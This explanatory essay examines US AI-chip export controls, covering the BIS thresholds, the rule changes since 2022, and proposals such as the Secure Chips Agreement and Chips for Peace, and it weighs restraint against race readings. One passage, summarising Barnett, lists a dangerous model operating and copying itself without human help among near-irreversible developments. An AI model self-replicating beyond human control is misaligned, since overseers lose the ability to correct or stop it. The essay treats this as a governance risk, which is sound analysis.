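# US chip export controls in AI governance: restraint or race

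## What the chip controls are and how they work

US chip export controls require government permission to ship advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, or the equipment and memory needed to make them, to China and certain other destinations. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of these rules on 7 October 2022 and has revised them several times since. They cover the processors used to train the largest AI models, so they affect AI development before a model is built.

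People who work on AI governance interpret the chip controls in two ways. Some see them as the enforceable part of a restraint regime, meaning rules and institutions that limit what developers of the most capable models may do, including developers in the countries that run the regime. Others see them as a race instrument, meaning a measure that puts one side ahead in AI without limiting that side. Both camps roughly agree on how the controls work, and they mostly disagree about the implications.

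### Why governments can reach compute

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first designed to draw images, but they became the standard hardware for this work because they can carry out the same operation on many pieces of data at once, which ordinary processors do not do nearly as well (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The American company Nvidia dominates the market. The computing power used to train or run a model is usually called compute. Large models' demand for compute doubles every 6 to 10 months, according to estimates cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, while the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles about every 1.43 years (17 months), so developers buy more chips to make up the difference.

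A rough calculation gives the scale. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which BIS proposed in January 2025 to control exports of a model's trained parameters. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. No real run keeps its chips at the peak. At an assumed 40 per cent of it, the run would occupy a single H100 for about 8,000 years, and a developer who wants to finish in ninety days needs some 32,500 of them, wired together closely enough to behave as one machine. Better algorithms bring the number down. The Chinese firm DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, a reduced version of the H100, for the model that made it famous. But a developer who finds such a saving can also spend it on a larger model, and the leading ones generally have. (Since chips differ so much in strength, analysts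 usually count stocks of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.)

Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates Nvidia's leading chips and does much of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) adds other inputs: chip design software, specialised chemicals and materials, and tools for etching, deposition and testing.

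A shortage at any of these points limits total output. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that if the supply of the newest memory cannot grow, every 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips made for China could delay about 75,000 of the company's more powerful B200s, because both use the same memory stacks.

Governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI. People can publish an algorithm in a paper and copy a trained model in minutes, but thirty thousand H100s fill a building and draw tens of megawatts. The chips also come from a handful of factories, and the manufacturers know who their customers are. However, several governments have some control over this supply chain, and the factories that are hardest to replace are outside the US, in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

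### Binding rules and voluntary ones

Most international efforts by governments to manage advanced AI are voluntary. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the main efforts up to early 2024. In July 2023 the Biden administration agreed "voluntary safeguards", such as security testing, with seven leading AI companies. That autumn the G7 countries issued the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers, and in November twenty-eight nations, including China, met at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain and commissioned a scientific report. A company or state that declined to take part would lose only some goodwill. The European Union's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI were binding, but such laws govern firms doing business in the EU or China.

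A US licence requirement can block a shipment to a Chinese laboratory without the laboratory's agreement. The US government can impose the requirement without a treaty or a new vote in Congress. The 2018 statute lets BIS put a rule into force without the notice and comment period that other US agencies must usually observe, and BIS has done so. Businesses complained that the October 2022 rule left them no time to prepare. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile equipment.

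It is less clear what larger arrangement chip controls could belong to. The Carnegie paper argues that AI will come under a regime complex rather than a single world authority. A regime complex is a collection of overlapping institutions and agreements on one subject, with none in charge of the others. Climate policy already works this way, with its treaties, scientific panel, funds and coalitions of cities. Different bodies can take on different tasks, a small group can move ahead where a universal one would stall, and countries can make progress before anyone has ratified a convention. But bodies also duplicate each other and leave gaps, and states that dislike one forum build a rival. The paper considers this last danger greatest between strategic adversaries and gives the United States and China as the example.

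The paper defines the parts of a regime complex as multilateral arrangements. The chip controls as BIS first issued them don't fit that definition, because one government decides them and the government most affected objects. They could still become part of a regime complex if other states adopted them, or if access to chips came to depend on commitments made elsewhere. They could equally drive rivals into separate institutions.

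### A control, step by step

The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the president restrict exports that could "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The act applies to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. BIS administers it through the Export Administration Regulations and the attached Commerce Control List. Whether a company needs a licence to ship a server full of AI chips depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If a licence is required, BIS decides whether to grant it.

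The item comes first, and here the rules are unusually exact. Data-centre AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the list, and BIS decides which ones by means of two scores. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed that a manufacturer prints on the data sheet. The exporter adds up all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip works at several bit lengths, uses the one that gives the highest score. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data do not count.

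Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score just by quoting its speed at a different precision. A chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers, but the smaller bit length offsets the higher speed. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

The other score relates that figure to the size of the chip:

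Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors. The rule of October 2023 combines the two scores in this way:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (strictest treatment) | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (lighter treatment) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
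| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The entry does not cover chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800, which excludes most gaming hardware. For the weaker 3A090.b chips, BIS created an exception that let sellers notify the agency and wait twenty-five days instead of applying for a licence.

The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. At 8 bits the chip runs about twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. Its density does not matter, because a TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls.

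Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after October 2023. Its peak of about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the first 3A090.b row begins. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, just under the second row's minimum of 3.2. Nvidia must have chosen both numbers deliberately. Neither formula includes memory, and Nvidia left the chip's fast memory in place. Memory often limits how quickly a model can answer its users, so the H20 was much better at running models than its score suggested.

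The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also move data on and off the chip at 600 gigabytes a second or more. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the assumption behind the second test, which was that AI capability comes from both raw processing power and the ability to network many chips, so slowing the links would make a cluster less capable. Nvidia cut the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processing power essentially unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the link test. It added a performance density test to stop buyers from assembling the power of restricted chips from a larger number of small ones.

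The controls tighten over time because the thresholds stay fixed while chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the strongest Nvidia chip available in the United States, the B300, with the strongest one Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules, the H20, and found that the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP. Per dollar, the ratio was 5.16, which is perhaps the fairer measure for a buyer who can order more chips. They acknowledge that both ratios are upper bounds, because the comparison assumes that nobody evades the rules and that no supplier outside US control sells anything as good.

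Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in the group under a US arms embargo. In October 2022 the licence requirement for chips applied only to China. BIS added Macau in January 2023. That October it extended the requirement to the other embargoed countries and to a further set that raise national-security or missile-proliferation concerns, leaving out close partners. BIS mainly feared that chips would reach China through those countries. It presumes approval for most applications for the additional countries, so the requirement there mainly lets BIS see who buys what.

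The controls depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are delivered. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, wherever it takes delivery. BIS introduced this rule after reading reports that Chinese firms were buying through foreign subsidiaries. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, records that BIS had to repeat the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, after the status of some of its other rules had become uncertain. BIS also keeps an Entity List of particular companies and institutions, and sales to them require a licence. The list's weakness is that it covers only those it names. After BIS listed Huawei, China's largest telecommunications manufacturer, Huawei sold its Honor business to a state-linked consortium, and BIS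 did not list Honor.

Some restrictions depend on how an item will be used. An exporter may need a licence for an otherwise ordinary item if it knows the item will go into a supercomputer in China or a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. Under related provisions, American citizens and companies may not help such a factory, even with goods that contain nothing American. These restrictions depend on what people know, and the regulations count ignoring plain warning signs as knowledge. BIS publishes lists of "red flags" so that sellers cannot easily claim they didn't know. In November 2026, BIS extended this kind of control to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

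BIS then decides whether to grant a licence, and it has considerable discretion. It may review an application with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which some trade lawyers regard as effectively a ban. The government can switch between these standards without changing the technical thresholds. It can also require a licence for a chip that no threshold covers, as it did in April 2025 for Nvidia's sales to China of the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. By August it had approved the sales, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 it moved the far more powerful H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions and alongside a 25 per cent charge. Exporters can therefore use the published thresholds to see when to apply for a licence, but how strict the controls are in a given month depends heavily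 on how the administration decides those applications.

The controls would have little effect if they applied only to exports from the United States, because hardly any of these chips are made there. US law covers foreign-made goods in two ways. Goods made abroad are subject to the regulations if they contain more than a minimal share of US content. The more powerful provision, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made with US technology, software or equipment, even if they have no US content. In 2020 BIS used it against any firm making chips for Huawei with US tools, and in October 2022 it added a version for advanced computing. Virtually every leading chip factory uses some US equipment, so a chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Shenzhen falls under the rule.

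BIS widened the rule again in December 2024 to cover more manufacturing equipment, and exempted countries with similar controls. Under a change it made in January 2025, a manufacturer that receives a design for an advanced logic chip from a company BIS has not approved must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre processor. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes how the November 2026 rule left fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

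The foreign direct product rule lets the US government act without anyone else's consent, but that power has limits. TSMC complies because it would otherwise lose its tools and its American customers. But BIS cannot search a warehouse in a foreign port on its own authority, and it has had difficulty inspecting even licensed buyers in China. For some of the most important manufacturing equipment, the US government also preferred to negotiate parallel controls with the Netherlands and Japan.

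### The rules since October 2022

BIS tightened the controls for about two years, then alternated between tightening and loosening them, sometimes within a few months. This chronology relies on the Congressional Research Service for most of the record to September 2025 and on BIS's own rules for the rest.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for China for chips above both a processing and a link-speed threshold, and for equipment used to make advanced chips |
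| October 2023 | BIS drops the link-speed test, adds performance density, and covers more countries and Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and puts 140 more entities on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
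| July–August 2025 | BIS allows H20 sales to China; the government is to receive 15 per cent of the proceeds |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | President Trump announces H200 sales to China; BIS adopts case-by-case review for them |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds licence requirements for five countries and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule |

While the earlier thresholds kept finished chips out of China, the memory control of December 2024 withholds a component that Chinese firms need to make their own AI chips. It applies to memory stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. It does not cover memory already in the same package as a processor, which is why the H20 could keep its fast memory and remain exportable.

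The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious item on the list, although BIS never enforced it. The Biden administration issued it five days before leaving office, and it sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and eighteen partner countries needed no licences. China, Russia, North Korea and a few others faced a presumption of denial, as most of them already did. The middle tier was new and contained most of the world's countries. Companies there could buy chips up to a cumulative allowance of computing power, or qualify their data centres as "validated end users", which gave them general permission to import. The rule also introduced the first control on model weights, the trained parameters of a model, for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a note by a trade law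 firm, describes the rule as offering access to large clusters and the best US models to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

This version came closest to offering chips in return for good conduct. It would have placed conditions on nearly every importing country, but it did not limit what American developers could train at home. Companies and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for eighteen months, leaving exporters unsure which parts still applied, until the rule of November 2026 removed most of it. The November rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster points out, and an exception for manufacturing.

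### What the government says the controls are for

The stated purposes of the rules have shifted somewhat. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that would serve its goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". It singled out large models that could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, along with cyberattacks, missile guidance and surveillance. AI safety researchers would recognise some of these concerns, but the rule covers only what China might do with such models, not whether the models themselves can be kept under control.

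The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for exports of the H200 chip, justifies loosening the controls by citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". The same reason could have been given for tightening them. The bureau's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to stop certain foreign actors from using computing power built on US technology, including in data centres abroad, "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules use "AI", because an executive order now requires the term.) The accompanying announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), pairs the restriction with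 a commitment to promote American technology around the world.

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* finds three aims common to the rules of 2022, 2023 and December 2024: to choke off China's access to the future of AI, to keep it from making or finding substitutes, and to protect American firms' revenue by letting them keep selling weaker chips.

The documents support the race view as far as intent is concerned, since no BIS rule is described as a limit on AI development in general. But this evidence is limited, because a rule can have effects its drafters did not intend, and defenders of the restraint view mostly argue from effects. They say that a world in which few actors can assemble a frontier cluster is easier to govern, whatever the Commerce Department's reasons for the controls. Critics of the controls also argue from effects, but they expect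 different ones.

The two camps' disagreement therefore depends on four questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether the controls hold, or whether smuggling, rented computing power and redesigned chips give Chinese developers most of what the rules deny them. If they do, neither camp's claims mean much. The second is whom the controls restrain if they hold. Slowing Chinese laboratories while American ones build as fast as they can finance it may reduce the number of dangerous projects, or it may only determine who runs them. The third is how China responds. It could depend on foreign suppliers for longer, build an industry that no US rule can reach, or use its control over materials such as rare earths to make Washington retreat. The fourth is whether other states join the controls and turn them into common rules, or whether the controls lead states, above all China, to withdraw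 from cooperation on AI.

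## The case that chip controls are the enforceable part of a restraint regime

People who see the controls as restraint usually begin with the weak enforcement of voluntary agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US is staying with self-regulation. A company that breaks a morally binding promise risks little more than bad publicity, as with the summit declarations and the Hiroshima code.

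On this view, withholding chips is the sanction that a restraint regime otherwise lacks. The few governments that control the supply can refuse a sale without first settling how dangerous AI is. One government can start alone, as the United States did in October 2022, and others can join later, which is roughly how nuclear exporters came to share rules. Once suppliers agree on whom to refuse, they can also agree on the safety rules a buyer must follow, and a state that ignored those rules would lose access to chips it badly wants.

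Much of this argument is about what the controls could become, as its proponents openly acknowledge. That makes it harder to test than a claim about the controls' present effects.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

The most complete version of this case is Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes the October 2022 rules as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips and sets out what else such a regime would need.

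The proposed restraint regime would start with domestic law. Governments would require developers to give notice of any training run above about 10^26 operations, and eventually to submit a risk assessment before the run, as operators of nuclear plants do. Auditors would check the largest data centres, and independent testers would examine models before release. If a company refused these requirements, governments would stop it from accumulating the chips needed for a frontier run. An International AI Agency would sit above the national regulators, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would turn national rules into common safeguards, monitor compliance with them and help to spread the benefits of AI.

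The Secure Chips Agreement would enforce those safeguards. Its model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose Article III restricts members' exports of nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the AI agency had not found compliant. A state could gain access by coming into compliance, so the agreement is a form of conditional access, in which suppliers sell chips to any country or company that meets stated safety and verification conditions.

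Belfield thinks supplier states currently cooperate because they share American worries about China and rely on the American alliance. They would later have another reason to join the agreement, because a government that has imposed costly safety rules on its own developers will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercuts them, much as high-tax countries resent tax havens. Buyers would join to get chips. The agreement would leave most of the industry alone, since it would cover only about one in 400,000 of the chips made.

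He expects the agreement to grow in four phases. In the first, every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and makers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with.

In the second phase, members add a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and inspectors check the registry at random. A frontier run needs so many chips that even a small random sample is likely to reveal a diversion large enough to support one. Suppose a registry lists three million chips and 30,000 of them, about enough for a run of 10^26 operations in ninety days, are not at their recorded locations. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, provided that nobody can keep the inspector out.

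The third phase puts security features into the chips, such as a remote off-switch or a way to prove their location. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the AI agency only in the fourth phase.

The first three phases would look much the same if the US government cared only about staying ahead of China. They make existing export refusals harder to evade, whatever the refusals are for, so even years of progress on registries and audits might not show whether a restraint regime was coming. The fourth phase would show that, but Belfield says policymakers need not commit to it any time soon.

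His paper also contains a more drastic idea, a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models. If the project went well, chipmakers might sell it their newest products first, or even exclusively. That would limit American developers more than anything else he proposes, but export law could not require it, because a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export.

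### The comparison with uranium enrichment

Uranium is fairly common, but less than 1 per cent of it is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. The plants are costly and difficult to build, so inspectors can learn a good deal about a country's nuclear programme by watching them.

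Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium because each depends on a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate. He agrees with critics of an IAEA for AI that a finished model is intangible software, but argues that its training is not intangible. In 2024 he estimated that, if trends continued, a leading training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts, about as much power as a city of a million people uses. He also argues that the chip supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59.

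The comparison with enriched uranium is good as far as the training run but much weaker after it. Inspectors can weigh and account for uranium, whereas anyone who holds a model can copy it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models total about a terabyte, and a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful. He regards verifying that a model has been deleted as an unsolved problem. A regime that works through chips therefore has to act before training, because afterwards it would have to watch every small cluster that could run the model.

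The other difficulty is that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year according to the estimates that Barnett collects. Physics fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, and states have had decades to design safeguards around that amount. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,500 H100s for ninety days. After three years at the slow rate, about 1,200 of the same chips could match it in the same time. At the fast rate, one chip could do so in two weeks. The range is very wide, but at either rate a threshold has to keep coming down, and it eventually reaches equipment that nobody can realistically monitor. Belfield accepts the general point, writing that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling stopped working or algorithms improved significantly.

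### Why withheld chips remain a lever

A one-off embargo on a durable good loses force once the buyer has stocked up. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. A developer who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying, so suppliers can renew or withdraw access every year or two.

At the rates already cited for the growth in large models' demand for compute, a stock of chips just big enough for a leading training run will, three years later, provide between a twelfth and a sixty-fourth of the compute such a run needs, even though the chips still run as fast as when they arrived.

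The argument from obsolescence is more limited than its supporters tend to admit, because chips become obsolete relative to the frontier, while danger presumably depends on what a model can do. Denying a laboratory new chips will probably keep it behind its rivals, but it will not keep it below a fixed level of capability, particularly as better algorithms get more out of old chips. Suppliers therefore have a strong hold over a state that wants to compete, but rather little over one that would settle for a dangerous model three years late. Obsolescence helps a restraint regime only indirectly, by giving ambitious states a continuing reason to meet its conditions.

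The If Anyone Builds It site, companion to a 2025 book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a draft treaty that would halt dangerous AI development. Its *Article VI: AI Chip Production Monitoring* would presume that members may buy chips, which last only a few years, but not chipmaking equipment, because a country could otherwise join, build its own chip industry and leave. Chips give suppliers leverage only until buyers can make comparable ones, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that seeing American chips as a permanent chokepoint is already outdated.

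### Chips for Peace, the Pause Button and the Closing Window

Three other proposals use chips in a similar way, though they ask for different amounts of restraint. The closest to Belfield's is *Chips for Peace*, by Cullen O'Keefe (2024), formerly of OpenAI. Its title comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. It proposes that states make three commitments together: to regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, to share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and to coordinate to keep non-members from acquiring high-risk systems. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of the rules, and export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting members. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

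He thinks this could begin as a new COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. Allies might eventually insist on formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the stronger members, in practice the United States. He also acknowledges several weaknesses. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so each refusal does the buyer more economic harm. States may regulate their national champions leniently, and may not regulate their own government's AI projects at all. If benefit-sharing is badly designed, a country could collect its chips and model weights and then defect.

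Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to stop large training runs altogether. Their "Compute Pause Button" would combine limits built into hardware, records that follow each chip and its users, and legal rules. They compare it to taxation, where a code defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it in advance and auditors look for cheats afterwards. The legal rules would include export controls, but these would work very differently from today's. A multilateral body would set the thresholds, sort buyers into classes and decide how many chips each class could have, and national agencies would issue the licences.

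The same paper proposes capping how many advanced chips the world makes and dividing the total among producing countries, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled drugs. Such a cap would limit supply to Nvidia's American customers as well as its Chinese ones, which no current export control does. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined state can defeat this sort of sanction, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and accepted the isolation that followed.

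Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how long any of this will remain possible. He assumes that governments might one day want to ban training above some amount of compute, and lists fifteen developments that would make a ban harder. For example, chips might spread too widely for anyone to find them, developers might learn to train one model across many small sites, or companies might become powerful enough to block restrictions. He judges five developments almost impossible to reverse: progress in algorithms, the arrival of new AI methods, someone training a dangerous model, its weights getting out, and such a model starting to operate and copy itself without human help.

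The chip controls mainly address the risks of losing track of existing chips and of new production, both of which he rates as difficult to reverse. He is fairly optimistic about keeping track of new production. He calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants export controls to preserve it by keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection later. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise treats non-proliferation of chips as important for checking compliance with an international agreement. Neither work describes the controls as directly limiting the five nearly irreversible developments, most of which could just as easily begin in an American laboratory.

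For existing chips, Barnett advises governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and promote remote access instead, because rented chips stay in a few large data centres that inspectors can find. This advice fits poorly with current policy, since much of BIS's November 2026 rule restricts remote access for Chinese companies. Renting is a loophole if the aim is to deny China compute, but someone preparing a restraint regime would rather a Chinese developer rent chips in a large, cooperative data centre than own them, because the operator can see how much compute the developer uses and can cut it off.

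### Whether an option is a restraint

Belfield writes that strengthening chip export controls "preserves the option" of using the supply of chips to back safety rules later. For Barnett, keeping the option means major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to think the risks were unacceptable. Neither claims that the controls restrain AI development in general today.

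A restraint regime has to limit developers in the states that run it. While the US government only has the option to create one, American companies may train models as large as they can pay for.

The option may still be worth having. Its value depends on how likely governments are to use chip controls, how likely the controls are to work when used, how much harm they would then avert, and the drawbacks of keeping the option open in the meantime. Waiting does not clearly improve any of these. Better algorithms and new chip suppliers weaken the controls each year. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political influence and societies to come to depend on their products, which would make governments less willing to act. A frightening incident could make them more willing, but he warns that the point of no return is not clear, so governments may recognise it only after passing it.

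The two writers share a vocabulary but disagree about urgency. In 2024 Belfield compared his institutions to nuclear ones that took decades to build, and saw no hurry to commit to them. Barnett, writing in August 2026, thinks several of the changes that would defeat such institutions are already under way. If Barnett is right, the case for holding the option supports using it fairly soon.

Belfield also expected the controls to get steadily stronger, whatever governments decided to do with them. They did for a few months, but BIS has since loosened them several times. In return for allowing H20 sales, the US government asked for a share of the proceeds, though it could in principle have asked for safety tests. If the government is willing to trade the controls for revenue, there is little assurance that it will use them for restraint later.

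### The downsides Belfield lists

Belfield himself names three downsides, the first being that refusing chips encourages smuggling, algorithms that need less compute, and a separate supply chain. He replies that the existing controls already create these incentives, that most assessments found the diversion small, and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. The first point is sound, though a wider agreement would extend the same incentives to every other country it excluded. The other two were estimates from September 2024 and need to be checked against later evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls also assume someone can check how buyers use chips, detect diversion through third countries and stop the same buyers from renting compute, but provide none of these abilities themselves. The first three phases of the Secure Chips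 Agreement are largely an attempt to provide them.

The second downside is hierarchy. Many states resent the NPT for dividing the world into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not, and a chips agreement would invite the same complaint. Belfield thought that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might chafe. He gives no direct answer, although his AI agency would have a duty to share benefits, and O'Keefe makes that duty central. The Emirates have so far chosen to take part. In November 2026 they joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*), which is a much smaller commitment than submitting their data centres to inspection.

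The third is tension with China, where critics fear that denying it chips will provoke the race the controls are meant to slow. Belfield answers that the 2024 controls simply cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would let it regain access if it gave verifiable assurances. He adds that any critic has to take into account that controls already exist and have bipartisan support in the US.

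The way back depends on the International AI Agency, but elsewhere in the same paper he expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and Western fear of espionage. A state that cannot join the agency could qualify only if the agency were willing to inspect non-members, and he does not describe how that would work. O'Keefe leaves Chinese membership open, but notes that his scheme would be seriously weakened without China if China builds its own chip industry.

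### Nationality and safety conduct

The present controls depend on a buyer's location, ownership and military links, not on how carefully it tests its models. The licence requirements that BIS added in November 2026 also apply by country, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A laboratory in Shanghai that adopted every safeguard Belfield recommends would still need a licence for an H100, while one in San Francisco could buy as many as it liked even if it abandoned all its safety testing.

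A sanction encourages good conduct only if good conduct lifts it. As they stand, the controls may reduce the number of laboratories able to train frontier models, but they give no laboratory a reason to train more carefully. The claim that they enforce safety norms is therefore wrong about the present, even if Belfield is entirely right about the future.

The Diffusion Rule came close to conditional access. A middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, and could double that by agreeing to align its export controls with American security standards, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. This shows that BIS can write a rule that gives a government more chips if it changes its policies. But the required change was to guard the chips better and keep them from China, and China had no way to qualify.

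*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a fuller arrangement, somewhat like the NPT, in which members follow common norms of safe development and together restrict what non-members can get. Taken literally, such an agreement would also bind the United States. If inspectors found American developers ignoring the safeguards, Taiwan would have to stop shipping TSMC's chips to them, which is hard to imagine given how much Taiwan relies on the US for its defence. In practice, American compliance would depend on American law, and the federal government chose self-regulation in September.

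The United States could also use the controls as a bargaining tool to secure restraint. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to obtain a mutual agreement. The threat would produce restraint only if the US government eased the pressure once China complied and held American developers to the same limits, and the current rules don't commit it to do either.

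## The case for chip controls as a tool of competition: deny chips or sell them

Most American officials and executives who argue over the chip controls see chips as an asset in a contest with China, rather than seeing the controls as part of a restraint regime. They disagree about how to use that asset. Supporters of denial want to withhold advanced chips so that American developers gain a lead too large for Chinese developers to close. Supporters of managed sale would let China buy chips somewhat less advanced than the best, to keep its developers on American technology and give Washington something to trade. The US government has followed both strategies since 2022, sometimes in the same year.

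Supporters of denying chips also defend the policy on safety grounds. They argue that a country well ahead of its rivals can take the time to be careful, though it might not do so.

### The argument from a lead

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) is probably the best-known case for denial. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote it just after DeepSeek's cheap models had persuaded many people that the controls were pointless. He replied that the models were about as cheap as one should expect. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about 4 a year. DeepSeek's V3 came about a year after the American models it resembled, and its lower quality would have cost perhaps half as much to train even without that year's progress. Together these meant V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as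 the American models, and he doubted that the real saving was even that large.

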